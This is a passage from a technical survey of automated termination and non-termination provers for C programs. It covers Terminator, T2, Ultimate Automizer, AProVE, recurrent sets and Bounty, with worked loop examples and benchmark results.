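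By Ramsey's theorem, such an invariant implies termination. If every pair of elements in an infinite set has one of finitely many colours, the theorem guarantees an infinite subset whose pairs all have the same colour.

Suppose a program has a disjunctively well-founded transition invariant but has an infinite run s₀, s₁, s₂, …. For any two positions a < b, the program can go from s_a to s_b, so the pair (s_a, s_b) lies in at least one of T₁, …, Tₙ. We can colour each pair of positions with the index of one such relation. By Ramsey's theorem, infinitely many positions have pairs that all share one colour k. The states at these positions form an infinite chain in which each step belongs to T_k. But T_k is well-founded, so the infinite run cannot exist.

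A single integer ranking function also bounds the number of iterations, as it did for the counting loop. The Ramsey argument does not directly give a bound, and Steila and Yokoyama (2015) note in *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem* that bounds are hard to extract from the original proof because Ramsey's theorem is a purely classical result.

Hurd's *Proof Pearl* formalises Terminator's analysis in higher-order logic and proves that a program terminates if the analysis succeeds. The proof covers only the method, so a bug in the implementation could still produce a wrong verdict.

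### The Windows driver experiment

Cook and colleagues tested Terminator on the 23 Windows device drivers that Microsoft used to test its Static Driver Verifier, which already had a safety checker and a model of how Windows calls a driver. The drivers ranged from 1,000 to 35,000 lines of code. Each has 5 to 10 dispatch routines, the functions that Windows calls, and Terminator had to show that every routine always returns.

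Terminator found 8 bugs that Windows kernel developers confirmed. One was in a function that reads from a serial port by calling another driver in a loop until it has received the requested number of bytes. If the other driver reports success but delivers zero bytes, the count never rises and the loop can run forever. Terminator returned a path 2,531 steps long for this bug. An ordinary test would reveal the bug only if the other driver misbehaved in this way during the test.

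Of the 73 reports, 65 were false alarms and only 8, or 11%, were real bugs. Seven drivers had no reports, seven had at least one real bug, and the other nine had only false alarms. Most false alarms came from loops that walk through a linked list, because the ranking step could not measure the length of a list. Others came from bit operations, which the safety checker treated imprecisely. Cook and colleagues write that a driver's developer can easily recognise most of the false alarms. An automatic grader has no developer to consult, so it could not treat such reports as evidence that the code runs forever.

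Running times ranged from 5 seconds to about 44 hours (158,746 seconds). The median was a little over four minutes, and three drivers accounted for 96% of the total time. Size alone did not explain the differences, as one driver with 5,500 lines took 34 hours while another with 8,000 took less than three minutes. Terminator spent almost all of its time in the safety check, even though it had several shortcuts. For example, it first checked each loop from arbitrary starting values, ignoring the code before it. If that failed, it added the earlier code in the same function, and only then the rest of the program.

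### T2 and lexicographic arguments

The third round on the bubble sort program shows why the safety check is expensive. The checker has to prove that the assertion holds after any number of further steps, so it needs an invariant that connects the saved values to the current ones. One that works is

(i = i0 and j0 < j ≤ i)  or  i < i0.

The checker must find this formula itself, and longer loop bodies need more complicated formulas. *Ramsey vs. Lexicographic Termination Proving* (Cook, See and Zuleger, 2013) therefore changed the form of the argument in T2, a later prover from the Terminator project. T2 looks for a lexicographic ranking function, which for the bubble sort program is (i, i − j). The assertion becomes "i has fallen, or i has not risen and i − j has fallen", again with lower bounds on the saved values.

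This relation is itself well-founded, so the proof does not need Ramsey's theorem, and T2 has to compare only consecutive visits to the inner test. The rewritten program calls `exit()` after the assertion, so the checker never has to follow the run beyond the next visit.

The ranking step does more work in return, because the order of the functions now matters. T2 keeps a list of all the cycles it has found and tries each new one at every position, solving for a complete set of linear functions each time. In the bubble sort program, T2 finds the inner cycle first and ranks it with i − j. When it then finds the outer cycle, it cannot put that cycle after the inner one, because every linear function that ranks the inner cycle can increase in the outer cycle. It puts the outer cycle before the inner one instead, which gives (i, i − j).

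T2 recomputes all the functions each time, since an early choice may later prove unsuitable. For example, a variable d that decreases in the first cycle ranks that cycle, but is useless if the second cycle sets d to an arbitrary value. When several positions work, T2 picks one at random and keeps the others in case it has to backtrack. It returns "unknown" if no position works and no alternatives remain. Adding a cycle to a list of n cycles requires n + 1 attempts, while trying every order would require (n + 1)!.

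Some programs have a simple Ramsey-based argument but no linear lexicographic one:

```c
while (x != 0) { if (x > 0) x = x - 1; else x = x + 1; }
```

Terminator's condition that either x or −x has fallen from a non-negative value covers every run. But each iteration lowers one and raises the other, so neither can come first in a lexicographic pair. T2 works around this by adding a variable that records which branch the first iteration took and proving the two cases separately.

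The researchers compared the two kinds of argument on 390 programs, including device drivers and code from the Apache web server and the PostgreSQL database, with a limit of 300 seconds per program. The Ramsey-based procedure timed out on 68 programs, and the lexicographic one timed out on 42 of those and no others. Both procedures ran inside T2 on the same input files, so the comparison is a fair test of the two kinds of argument. However, some of those files ignored dynamically allocated memory, so the results are weaker evidence about full C.

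### Cooperation between the two steps

T2's ranking step still used only the one cycle that the safety checker had reported, so it could choose a function that fitted this cycle but failed when the program took another route. *Better Termination Proving through Cooperation* (Brockschmidt, Cook and Fuhs, 2013) gives the example of a version of bubble sort whose counters go up to a limit n. On a path that skips the inner loop's increments, j looks constant and j − i looks like a good ranking function. Once the ranking step takes the inner loop into account, n − i is clearly better.

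Their solution is a graph that contains two copies of the program. The safety copy stays unchanged and describes the states that the program can reach. The termination copy contains only the steps that might still occur infinitely often. A run starts in the safety copy and can jump to the termination copy at any loop. When the ranking procedure receives a cycle, it looks at all the steps around that cycle in the termination copy and searches for a function that no step increases and at least one step decreases towards a bound. An infinite run can take such a decreasing step only finitely often, so T2 deletes that step from the termination copy.

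In the bubble sort program, no step raises i and every complete outer iteration lowers it, so T2 can delete the step that begins a new outer iteration. The remaining inner loop is ranked by i − j, so T2 deletes that too, leaving no cycles in the termination copy. The deletions are sound because any infinite run would eventually stop using the deleted steps, and the safety copy can still describe the part of the run before that point. If T2 deleted the same steps from the safety copy, the inner loop would become unreachable, and T2 could declare it harmless without having ranked it.

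Brockschmidt and colleagues tested the new version on 449 programs, 181 of which were known not to terminate. For each prover, the table gives the share of these 181 that it proved nonterminating and the share of the other 268 that it proved terminating. Whether eight of the 268 terminate, including the Collatz loop, was unknown.

| Prover | Proved terminating | Proved non-terminating |
|---|---|---|
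| T2 with cooperation | 91.4% | 96% |
| T2, lexicographic only | 70.5% | 99% |
| Terminator | 66.0% | 100% |

Cooperation raised the success rate on terminating programs by about 21 percentage points, a much larger gain than the move to lexicographic arguments gave on this set. It slightly lowered the rate on non-terminating programs, partly because of a bug in the SMT solver.

The experiment also tested whether a prover should collect invariants in advance. AProVE, which at the time did not look for invariants on demand, proved that 73.5% of the 268 programs terminate without using any invariants. When the researchers first ran a separate tool that generated as many invariants as it could, AProVE's share fell to 69.0%. The invariant generator sometimes timed out, and the many facts it produced slowed the termination proof. T2 avoids this by using the safety checker to find only the invariants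 that a given ranking function needs.

The version of T2 with cooperation returns "unknown" when it finds no ranking function for a reported cycle and cannot prove that the program runs forever. Like Terminator, it can also run out of time in the safety check. T2's source code is on GitHub under the MIT licence, but the last stable release was in May 2017.

### Ultimate Automizer and the subtraction of paths

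Ultimate Automizer, from the University of Freiburg, treats a program as a set of infinite sequences of statements, called traces, and tries to show that none of them can actually run forever. The algorithm picks one lasso-shaped trace, finds a ranking function for it, and works out which other traces the same argument covers. It then removes that trace and all the others covered from the program, and repeats this on what is left.

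Every infinite trace of the bubble sort program is an endless sequence of two steps: INNER, one pass through the inner loop, and OUTER, one pass through the outer loop's own statements. If the algorithm starts with the trace that enters the outer loop and then repeats INNER forever, the ranking step returns the ranking function i − j. The same function works if the program completes a hundred outer iterations before it gets stuck in the inner loop, so the argument covers every trace that consists only of INNER from some point on.

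Ultimate Automizer finds this generalisation mechanically. It represents a set of traces as a Büchi automaton, a finite graph with program statements on its edges and some marked states. The automaton accepts an infinite trace if a path with those statements visits a marked state infinitely often. For the sample trace, the automaton is a lasso with one marked state, at the start of the cycle.

The algorithm adds a helper variable, `oldrnk`, which holds the value of the ranking function at the last visit to the marked state and is infinite before the first visit. It labels each state of the automaton with a fact about `oldrnk` and the program's variables. At the marked state, the fact includes i − j < `oldrnk`, which means the ranking function has fallen since the last visit. These facts prove that the trace ends. The algorithm can then merge states with identical facts and add any edge whose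 statement preserves them. Before the first visit to the marked state, the only fact is that `oldrnk` is infinite. No program statement changes that, so any sequence of statements can come before the cycle.

The first subtraction removes every trace that consists only of INNER from some point on, so the remaining traces contain OUTER infinitely often. The algorithm might next take the trace that repeats OUTER forever and rank it with i. The statements of INNER change neither i nor `oldrnk`, so the automaton can allow any number of them between two OUTER passes. It then accepts every trace with infinitely many OUTER passes, so a second subtraction leaves nothing and the verdict is "terminates".

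Each automaton comes with its own complete proof, so Ultimate Automizer doesn't need Ramsey's theorem or an order among the ranking functions. Where Terminator uses a safety checker, Ultimate Automizer checks whether the automata found so far accept every trace of the program. This check can be slow because the algorithm has to construct the complement of each automaton, which accepts exactly the traces that the original rejects. On one benchmark of 727 lines, the 2014 implementation spent 111 of 124 seconds on it. A 109-line bubble sort benchmark took 5 seconds and ten automata, five of which needed only a trivial ranking function such as f = 0, because their traces were impossible for simpler reasons.

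Heizmann and colleagues prove that every terminating program splits into finitely many automata of this kind. The algorithm may not find them, however, because the ranking functions it needs may lie outside the tool's templates. If the ranking step fails on a sample trace, the algorithm stops and reports that it is unable to decide. It can also run out of time in the automaton check, or keep finding new traces without ever covering them all. The researchers describe a variant that returns a smaller program made up of the traces it has not yet covered. A person can then inspect that program, or a monitor can watch for those traces while the original runs. For grading, this is more informative than "unknown", because it separates the part of the code with a proof from the part without one.

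The 2014 version of Ultimate Automizer proved termination for 236 of the 260 programs known to terminate in Brockschmidt and colleagues' benchmark set. T2 with cooperation solved 14 programs that Ultimate Automizer could not, but failed on 5 that Ultimate Automizer solved. Ultimate Automizer is still under active development, and Ultimate's *Awards* page lists it as the overall winner of SV-COMP 2026, with a further award in the termination category.

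Even perfect ranking of lassos would leave some programs undecided:

```c
int k = 1;
while (1) {
    int j = 0;
    while (j < k) j = j + 1;
    k = k + 1;
}
```

Over the mathematical integers this program runs forever, but none of its lassos does. A lasso that stays in the inner loop ends when j reaches k. Any other lasso repeats a fixed pattern of inner passes, but the program makes one more inner pass each time k rises, so its run soon departs from that pattern. Ultimate Automizer's algorithm can rank and subtract one lasso after another, but the infinite run always remains. Terminator has the same problem, because every cycle its safety checker reports must end. Unless a separate method proves that the program runs forever, both tools run until they time out and return "unknown".

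## Pointers and machine integers: AProVE and the semantics of C

Terminator, T2 and Ultimate Automizer reason about a model of a C program, so their verdicts are right only if the model behaves like the compiled program. The two can differ in many ways. This loop counts down from n:

```c
for (unsigned i = n; i >= 0; i--) ;
```

In a model with mathematical integers, i falls by 1 at each iteration until it reaches −1 and the loop stops. The function f = i is a valid ranking function, so the verdict is "terminates". In C, however, an `unsigned` variable cannot be negative. Subtracting 1 from 0 gives 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit unsigned integer, so the condition i ≥ 0 always holds and the loop never ends.

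Memory can cause the same kind of error:

```c
int a[4];
for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

The array's elements are a[0] to a[3], so the last iteration writes past the array's end. If the compiler placed i directly after the array, that write sets i back to 0 and the loop starts again. The C standard treats such a write as undefined behaviour, so it places no requirements on what the program does, including whether it halts. As Emrich, Hensel and Giesl (2023) explain in *AProVE*, T2 ignores writes to memory and treats each read as if it could return any value. In T2's model, the write therefore cannot reset i, so i rises from 0 to 5 and 4 − i is a ranking function.

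AProVE, a prover from RWTH Aachen University, models memory byte by byte. It returns "terminates" only if it can also prove that the program is memory safe, meaning that the program never uses memory it has not allocated.

### From C code to a symbolic execution graph

The method goes back to Ströder, Giesl and colleagues, in *Automatically Proving Termination and Memory Safety for Programs with Pointer Arithmetic*, whose main example is the C library function that measures the length of a string. A C string is a sequence of bytes that ends with a zero byte, so the function moves a pointer along until it finds one:

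```c
int length(char *str) {
    char *s = str;
    while (*s != 0) s = s + 1;
    return s - str;
}
```

AProVE first uses the Clang compiler to translate the program into LLVM code, a simple intermediate language between C and machine code. Loops become jumps, and each memory access becomes a separate instruction. The translation also settles details that C leaves open, such as how many bytes an `int` occupies.

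Clang's optimisations have to stay off. According to AProVE's *Experimental Evaluation of "Proving Termination of Programs with Bitvector Arithmetic by Symbolic Execution"*, an optimising compiler may delete an endless loop if the function's return value does not depend on it. A program can therefore run forever in AProVE's model and still finish when compiled with optimisation.

AProVE then executes the LLVM code symbolically, with symbols in place of concrete values. Each step leads to an abstract state, which stands for many concrete states at once and has four parts:

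- the call stack, with the next instruction and a symbol for each local variable;
- a knowledge base of formulas about the symbols, such as s ≤ end;
- a list of the allocated memory regions;
- a list of known memory contents, such as "address end holds 0".

Suppose that the bytes from `str` to some address `end` are allocated and that the byte at `end` is 0. Before the loop reads the byte at `s`, AProVE has to prove that `s` lies in the allocated region. If it can't, it moves to a special error state. After the read, it considers two cases. If the byte is 0, the loop ends. If not, `s` cannot equal `end`, because the two addresses hold different values. Since `s ≤ end`, we get `s < end`, so `s + 1` is also in the region and the next read is safe.

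Executing the loop this way could go on forever, with a new abstract state for every value of s. AProVE therefore merges the old and new states when execution returns to the same instruction. The merged state is more general and keeps only the facts that hold in both. Here, those facts are that s lies between `str` and `end` and that `end` holds 0. The next iteration leads to a state that the merged state already covers, so AProVE can draw an edge back to the merged state. The resulting symbolic execution graph is finite, and every possible run of the program follows some path in it.

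### Integer transition systems and the back ends

An infinite run must eventually stay inside a cycle of the graph. AProVE turns each group of connected cycles into an integer transition system, a set of program points with formulas for the steps between them. For the string loop, the important part is

s < end,  s′ = s + 1,  end′ = end.

The problem no longer involves memory, and the linear methods find the ranking function end − s. If the string "abc" occupies addresses 100 to 103, end − s takes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. AProVE needed s < end to prove memory safety, and the same fact makes the ranking function valid.

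If all of the transition systems terminate, so does the program. The program may also terminate when one of them doesn't, because merging discards information and can leave paths in the graph that no real run follows. AProVE can therefore use an infinite run of a transition system to prove that the program does not terminate only if the graph models the program exactly and the run is reachable from the program's start.

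An error state in the graph is equally inconclusive. It means that AProVE failed to prove memory safety, not that it found a bug. A program that halts can therefore receive "unknown" because of a harmless array access that AProVE could not verify. However, a "terminates" verdict from AProVE also means that it proved memory safety, so a grader learns more from it than from the same verdict by a tool that does not check memory.

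AProVE's back end searches for termination proofs, and separate tools look for infinite runs. The 2026 entry in the Termination Competition (termCOMP), a yearly contest that covers C programs and more abstract systems, combined AProVE with KoAT and LoAT. KoAT proves termination and computes upper bounds on running time, and LoAT can prove that a transition system runs forever. Frohn (2026) reports in *termCOMP ’26* that this combination won the C category by 12 points. The result is weak evidence about the methods, since another entrant, MuVal, made a last-minute update and had 94 errors.

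T2 won the integer transition systems category in 2026, nine years after its last stable release. Those systems contain no pointers and use mathematical integers, so T2's gaps in modelling C do not matter there.

AProVE's precise analysis takes time. It can't give any useful answer until the graph is complete, and every additional fact in an abstract state slows down the steps that follow. For large programs it merges states more aggressively, including states from different branches. This keeps the graph small but may discard a fact that the termination proof needs.

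AProVE can also analyse a single function if a comment at the top of the file names the function and its argument types. A grader could then check a function without writing a `main` around it, but the prover would have to allow for every argument of those types, including ones that no caller would pass.

### Linked lists

The string loop had two addresses to subtract. A loop over a linked list has no such pair. The following program builds a list of n nodes by adding each new node at the front, then walks through it:

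```c
struct node { int value; struct node *next; };

struct node *head = NULL;
for (unsigned k = 0; k < n; k++) {
    struct node *fresh = malloc(sizeof *fresh);
    fresh->next = head;
    head = fresh;
}
for (struct node *p = head; p != NULL; p = p->next) ;
```

The second loop terminates because the last node's `next` pointer is `NULL`. If the program also kept a pointer `last` to that node and executed `last->next = head` before the walk, the list would become a circle, and the same loop would never end when n is at least 1. The loop's code is identical in both programs, so the verdict depends on an invariant about the heap, the part of memory that `malloc` allocates from.

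No program variable steadily decreases during the walk. Even the address in `p` can go up or down, because `malloc` may place the nodes in any order. The number of nodes still ahead of `p` does decrease, but the program never computes it. Most of Terminator's false alarms on Windows drivers came from loops like this one.

*Proving Termination of C Programs with Lists* (Hensel and Giesl, 2023) added this quantity to AProVE's abstract states. The paper's list invariant records where a list starts, its length ℓ, and the contents of its first and last nodes, including the last `next` pointer, which distinguishes a list that ends in `NULL` from a circular one.

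AProVE infers the invariant while it executes the first loop. After one iteration the heap holds a list of one node, and after two iterations a list of two. Earlier versions merged these states by keeping only the memory that existed in both, which lost every node but one. When the program later traversed the list, it followed a pointer to memory missing from the merged state, and the proof of memory safety failed. The new version merges the two lists into a list of length ℓ ≥ 1 that ends in `NULL`. It also adds the equation that ℓ equals the number of completed iterations, since that number was 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Each further iteration adds a node and raises both values by 1, so the merged description still holds.

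In the second loop, AProVE reads the first node's `next` pointer and considers two cases. If the pointer is `NULL`, the loop is about to end. If not, it differs from the pointer in the last node, so the list must have at least two nodes. AProVE can then split off the first node and describe the rest as a list of length ℓ − 1. The resulting transition system contains

ℓ ≥ 1  and  ℓ′ = ℓ − 1,

and ℓ is a ranking function. Without the `next` pointers of both the first and the last node in the invariant, AProVE could not have concluded that ℓ ≥ 2, and the proof would have failed.

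Few benchmark programs use lists, because existing tools could prove almost nothing about them. SV-COMP added 18 list programs in 2017, nine of which terminate. The new AProVE proved termination for seven of those nine and Ultimate Automizer for two, both of which build a list and never use it again. On 18 terminating list programs at termCOMP 2022, AProVE succeeded on 17 and Ultimate Automizer on one. Hensel and Giesl had submitted the termCOMP programs themselves, so the gap may be smaller on list code from other sources. Ultimate Automizer did better on SV-COMP's nine non-terminating list programs, with seven proofs to AProVE's five. List invariants matter less there, because proving non-termination requires only one infinite path.

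The invariant covers only lists without sharing, in which no two pointers lead to the same node. Hensel and Giesl describe more general recursive data structures as one of the main challenges for future work.

### Functions and recursion

Until about 2015, AProVE executed a function's body again at every call. This was slow for programs with many calls and impossible for recursive ones, since each call adds a frame to the call stack and the graph never becomes finite. The solution of Emrich and colleagues is to analyse each function separately and reuse the result. The following program has the same structure as their example:

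```c
int drain(int *cell) {
    if (*cell >= 0) { *cell -= 1; return drain(cell); }
    int result = *cell;
    free(cell);
    return result;
}

int main() {
    int i = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
    while (i > 0) {
        int *copy = malloc(sizeof *copy);
        *copy = i;
        i += drain(copy);
    }
}
```

If i is 3, `drain` lowers the copy from 3 to −1, frees the memory and returns −1, so i becomes 2. AProVE starts the analysis of `drain` from an abstract state that contains the call to `drain` but nothing about its caller. When the function calls itself, AProVE drops the lower stack frames, and the starting state already covers the state that remains. This closes a cycle in which the number in `cell` is at least 0 and falls by 1 on each pass, so the recursion ends.

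After a call to `drain`, AProVE combines the facts it had derived before the call with the fact that the result is negative. This is enough to prove that `main` terminates, because adding a negative number to `i` lowers it. The cycle inside `drain` does not appear in the transition system for `main`, so AProVE does not have to prove again that the cycle terminates.

This change matters for programs of realistic size. One SV-COMP set contains 263 terminating programs of 2,500 to 3,800 lines with many function calls, and the older version of AProVE failed on all of them. Emrich and colleagues report that the new version substantially narrowed the gap to the leading tools on large programs between 2017 and 2019. Among the other provers, Ultimate Automizer handles recursion with automata that track nested calls, while 2LS, which summarises each function, is limited to programs without recursion.

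### Integers that wrap around

Unsigned arithmetic in C is arithmetic modulo a power of two, usually 2³². If a result does not fit, the program keeps the remainder and carries on, and the standard defines this precisely. Some familiar laws then fail. Bryant and his colleagues give the example that x − y > 0 is equivalent to x > y for integers but not for fixed-width numbers. A programmer who relies on this law can turn a counting loop into an endless one:

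```c
unsigned i = 0, n = 11;
while (n - i > 0) i = i + 4;
```

Over the mathematical integers, n − i takes the values 11, 7, 3 and −1, and the loop stops. In C, the last subtraction gives 4,294,967,295, which is positive. The loop could stop only if i became 11, but i is always a multiple of 4, even after it wraps around.

Wraparound can also make a loop end:

```c
unsigned x = 1;
while (x > 0) x = x + 1;
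```

Here x rises to 4,294,967,295, then wraps to 0, which ends the loop. A prover that assumes mathematical integers would never find a termination proof and might report that the program runs forever. *Termination Analysis of Imperative Programs Using Bitvector Arithmetic* (Falke, Kapur and Sinz, 2012) says that nearly all termination methods for imperative programs at the time made this assumption, and calls it unsound and incomplete. AProVE's developers had made it too, and *Termination and Complexity Analysis for Programs with Bitvector Arithmetic by Symbolic Execution* (Hensel, Giesl and colleagues) describes their earlier approach as unsound in general for this reason.

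Signed overflow, by contrast, is undefined behaviour. If x in the last loop were an `int`, it would reach 2,147,483,647 and the next addition would overflow. On typical hardware the value would wrap to −2,147,483,648 and the loop would stop. But a compiler may assume that overflow never happens and remove the test, since x would then always be positive, and the loop would run forever. The C standard allows both outcomes, so a grader would do better to report an overflow bug.

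SV-COMP has a separate property for this bug, which Beyer and Strejček describe as requiring that operations on signed integers never overflow. A grader can combine this check with the termination check. If a verifier proves that no signed operation overflows, the program's signed arithmetic agrees with mathematical integers, and this objection to a simpler termination proof no longer applies. The check doesn't cover unsigned variables, whose wraparound is legal.

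AProVE handles wraparound by splitting cases. For the unsigned statement `x = x + 1`, the cases are

x < 4,294,967,295  and  x′ = x + 1,
x = 4,294,967,295  and  x′ = 0.

Each case is linear, so the usual ranking methods apply. In the loop above, 4,294,967,295 − x is a ranking function for the first case, and the second case exits the loop immediately. The alternative, a single formula with a modulo operation, is shorter but harder for the back end. Other tools apply integer reasoning to bitwise operations by replacing them with linear facts about their results, such as the fact that `x & y` is never larger than x when both are unsigned.

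Around 2016, AProVE's developers compared five provers on 118 terminating C programs, with a limit of 300 seconds per program. Most of the programs came from the evaluations of the other tools. The table shows how many programs each tool proved terminating.

| Prover | 52 programs with possible signed overflow | 66 programs without |
|---|---|---|
| AProVE | 34 | 61 |
| KITTeL | 27 | 33 |
| 2LS | 23 | 45 |
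| Juggernaut | 10 | 22 |
| Ultimate | not tested | 11 |

The version of Ultimate available at the time did not support fixed-width signed integers. AProVE proved termination for 65% of the programs with possible signed overflow and 92% of the others. Its successful proofs took 10.2 seconds on average in the first group and 5.6 seconds in the second. The groups contain different programs, so overflow may not explain the whole difference. AProVE lost 13 proofs when its developers switched off case splitting, and 11 proofs for programs with unsigned integers when they made it treat every value as signed.

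2LS was much faster, at about a third of a second per proof. It searches for lexicographic linear ranking functions directly over fixed-width numbers. Although the results are old and several of these tools have changed since, they show that a prover can model bit widths and still solve most small programs.

### Floating point, libraries and threads

Floating-point numbers have a rounding problem that is just as harmful to termination proofs as wraparound:

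```c
for (float x = 0; x < 20000000; x = x + 1) ;
```

A `float` stores 24 significant binary digits. When x reaches 16,777,216, the exact sum x + 1 needs a 25th digit, so the program rounds it back to 16,777,216 and the loop makes no further progress. In a model with real numbers, the loop would halt after 20,000,000 iterations. Emrich and colleagues note that AProVE does not support floating-point numbers, so it avoids this mistake but cannot analyze code that uses them. SV-COMP 2026 had a category for reachability in floating-point programs but none for termination.

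A prover needs a model of any library function whose source code is missing. AProVE has built-in rules for `malloc` and `free`, and Ströder and colleagues report that it can analyse an implementation of the string-copying function `strcpy`. If the prover assumes that a call to any other function may return any value and change any memory, it is likely to lose the invariants that the proof needs. If it assumes that the call always returns, its verdict covers only the caller. Code that reads from a network or a database makes many such calls, so a grader would have to supply models of them, and an error in a model could produce a wrong verdict.

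In a program with several threads, termination also depends on the scheduler. A thread that executes `while (!ready) ;` halts only if the scheduler runs another thread that sets `ready`. SV-COMP 2026 tested concurrent C programs for data races, overflow, memory safety and reachability, but not for termination.

### Which languages have a termination prover

Besides C, AProVE accepts Java, Haskell, Prolog and several forms of rewrite systems (sets of rules for replacing one expression with another), according to *AProVE*, a separate competition report by Hensel, Emrich and colleagues. The Java analysis works on bytecode, the instructions that Java compilers produce. It needs no rules for pointer arithmetic or for freeing memory, since Java has neither. However, neither SV-COMP nor termCOMP tested Java termination in 2026. The termCOMP categories covered C, logic programs, integer transition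 systems and rewriting.

Python, JavaScript and Rust appear neither in AProVE's list of languages nor in the categories of either competition. Rust has the most obvious route to a prover, because its standard compiler also produces LLVM code. But AProVE doesn't support all of LLVM, and its published evaluations on LLVM code use C programs compiled with Clang. Python and JavaScript code would first have to be translated into C or a transition system. The verdict would then apply to the translation, which can behave differently from the original even for a very simple loop. The table shows what happens in each language when i starts at 1 and a loop adds 1 to it as long as i > 0.

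| Language and type | What happens to i | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| C, `unsigned` | wraps to 0 | yes |
| C, `int` | overflows, which is undefined behaviour | the standard does not determine it |
| Java, `int` | wraps to −2,147,483,648 | yes |
| Rust, `i32` | wraps, or stops the program with an error, depending on compiler settings | yes |
| Python, `int` | grows without limit | no |
| JavaScript, `Number` | stops rising at 2⁵³ because of rounding | no |

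A careless translation from Python to C would change whether this loop terminates. Unbounded mathematical integers are the right model for Python's integers, at least, though not for C's.

SV-COMP 2026 also introduced a demonstration category for SV-LIB, a small language designed for verification tools. Beyer and Strejček list its clear formal semantics as a key feature and call such semantics "painfully missing" for C and Java. With a shared language like this, each prover might no longer need its own front end for every programming language. Someone would still have to write the translation into it and make sure that the translated program halts exactly when the original does.

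## Proving that a program runs forever, and checking verdicts independently

A prover can fail to find a ranking function for a loop that does terminate, because its template is too narrow, it is missing an invariant or it runs out of time. Most of the bugs that Terminator reported in Windows drivers were false alarms. A verdict of "does not terminate" therefore needs its own proof that at least one execution never ends.

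### Recurrent sets

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues introduced the standard form of this proof in *Proving Non-Termination* (2008). It uses a recurrent set, which is a set of program states with two properties:

- The program can reach at least one state in the set.
- From every state in the set, the program can take a step to a state in the set.

Once a program enters a recurrent set, it can always take another step without leaving, so it can run forever. Conversely, the states along an infinite execution form a recurrent set. A program therefore has an infinite execution exactly when it has a recurrent set.

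Consider again the loop that repeatedly subtracts y from x:

```c
while (x >= 0) x = x - y;
```

The states with x ≥ 0 and y = 0 have the second property, because the loop condition holds and the subtraction changes nothing. Whether they have the first, that the program can reach one of them, depends on the code before the loop. If x and y come from the user, the user can enter x = 7 and y = 0, and the program then runs forever. If the code returns early when y is less than 1, no execution enters the loop with y = 0, so these states don't prove that the program can run forever.

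Over the mathematical integers, the larger set with x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 is also recurrent, since subtracting a negative number raises x. In C, a signed x that keeps rising eventually overflows, which is undefined behaviour. When y = 0, x never changes, so it doesn't overflow. Proofs of non-termination, like proofs of termination, therefore depend on the model of the language.

Recurrent sets also cover infinite executions that never repeat themselves. For example, the program whose inner loop makes one more pass each time k increases has `while (1)` as its outer loop. Over the mathematical integers, every reachable state therefore has a successor, so the set of all reachable states is recurrent.

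Tools can search for recurrent sets with templates, much as they search for ranking functions. The template is a group of linear inequalities with unknown coefficients, and Farkas' lemma again removes the program variables. *DynamiTe* (2020) presents a tool that guesses the set from executions instead. Its first guess is the loop condition, which in the example is x ≥ 0. This guess fails because x = 2 and y = 3 lead to x = −1, which is outside the set. The tool then refines the guess, for example by adding y ≤ 0. Once it has a set that the program never has to leave, it checks whether the program can reach it. Any terminating runs it finds help with a later attempt to prove termination.

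### Closed recurrence sets

Programs that read input make the second property harder to check, because the solver has to find a suitable input for every state in the set. Take this loop:

```c
int x = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
while (x > 0) {
    int d = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
    x = x - d;
}
```

The states with x > 0 form a recurrent set, since d can be 0 every time. But the program can also leave the set, for example when d equals x.

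In 2014, Chen, Cook and colleagues proposed looking for a closed recurrence set, in which every state has at least one successor and all successors stay in the set. A tool can usually find such a set only by restricting the program's inputs. Every execution of the restricted program is also an execution of the original, so a single infinite execution is enough to prove that the original can run forever.

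*Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) explains how this method reduces the search to a series of safety checks. The tool treats the end of the loop as a bad state and uses a safety checker to test whether the program can reach it. Each time the checker finds a run that halts, the tool adds a restriction that excludes such runs. In the example, the checks could proceed as follows.

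1. The checker finds that the program skips the loop when x = 0. The tool restricts the first input to x > 0.
2. The checker finds a run with x = 1 and d = 1, which ends after one iteration. The tool restricts the second input to d < x.
3. The checker finds no halting run, because x − d is now always positive.

The tool must also prove that its restrictions never block the program. If they required d to be both smaller and larger than x, no run would exit the loop, but only because no run could complete an iteration. Here d = 0 is always allowed, so the proof is complete.

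### Loop acceleration

LoAT, the non-termination prover that AProVE uses, relies on loop acceleration. This technique replaces a loop with a formula for the combined effect of n iterations. For the loop `while (j < k) j = j + 1`, the formula is

n ≥ 1,  j + n ≤ k,  j′ = j + n,  k′ = k.

In the program with the growing inner loop, j starts at 0, so choosing n = k takes the program through the whole inner loop at once. One pass through the outer loop then becomes the single step k′ = k + 1, which turns an execution that never repeated itself into a simple cycle. The states with k ≥ 1 are recurrent for this step.

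Acceleration also helps a tool to reach infinite loops that lie deep in an execution:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < 1000000) i = i + 1;
while (i > 0) ;
```

The second loop never ends because i is 1,000,000 when it begins. A tool that follows the execution step by step has to get through a million iterations of the first loop to reach it. Accelerating the first loop reduces those iterations to one step.

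### PROTON's search for a repeated state

PROTON looks for infinite executions that repeat themselves. *A shallow dive into the depths of non-termination checking for C programs* (Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an improved version of its method, called Bounty. A program with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many states, so any infinite execution must return to an earlier state. Conversely, a program that can return to exactly the same state can run forever by repeating the same path with the same inputs.

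Bounty adds code to each loop that saves the variables in an arbitrary iteration and compares them with the current values in later ones. For the broken `gcd` function, the result looks roughly like this:

```c
int saved = 0; unsigned a0, b0;
while (a != b) {
    if (saved) assert(!(a == a0 && b == b0));
    else if (__VERIFIER_nondet_int()) { saved = 1; a0 = a; b0 = b; }
    if (a > b) a = a - b;
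    else       b = b - a;
}
```

Bounty and Terminator use almost the same code, but Terminator's assertion requires a ranking function to have decreased, while Bounty's requires only that the state has changed. If Bounty's assertion can fail, the program can run forever.

Bounty passes this code to CBMC, a bounded model checker. CBMC unwinds each loop by writing out a fixed number of copies of its body, then turns the result into one large formula. A solver then looks for inputs that make the assertion fail. With two copies, it can choose a = 0 and b = 5, which the code saves in the first iteration and which are unchanged in the second. If the solver finds no such inputs, Bounty tries again with more copies, up to 1,000 in the experiments.

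The table shows how many programs each tool proved non-terminating. Bounty had 7 minutes per program, and the other tools had 15 minutes because they also search for termination proofs.

| Source of the programs | Programs | Bounty | 2LS | CPAchecker | Ultimate Automizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP 2024 | 809 | 744 | 685 | 626 | 545 |
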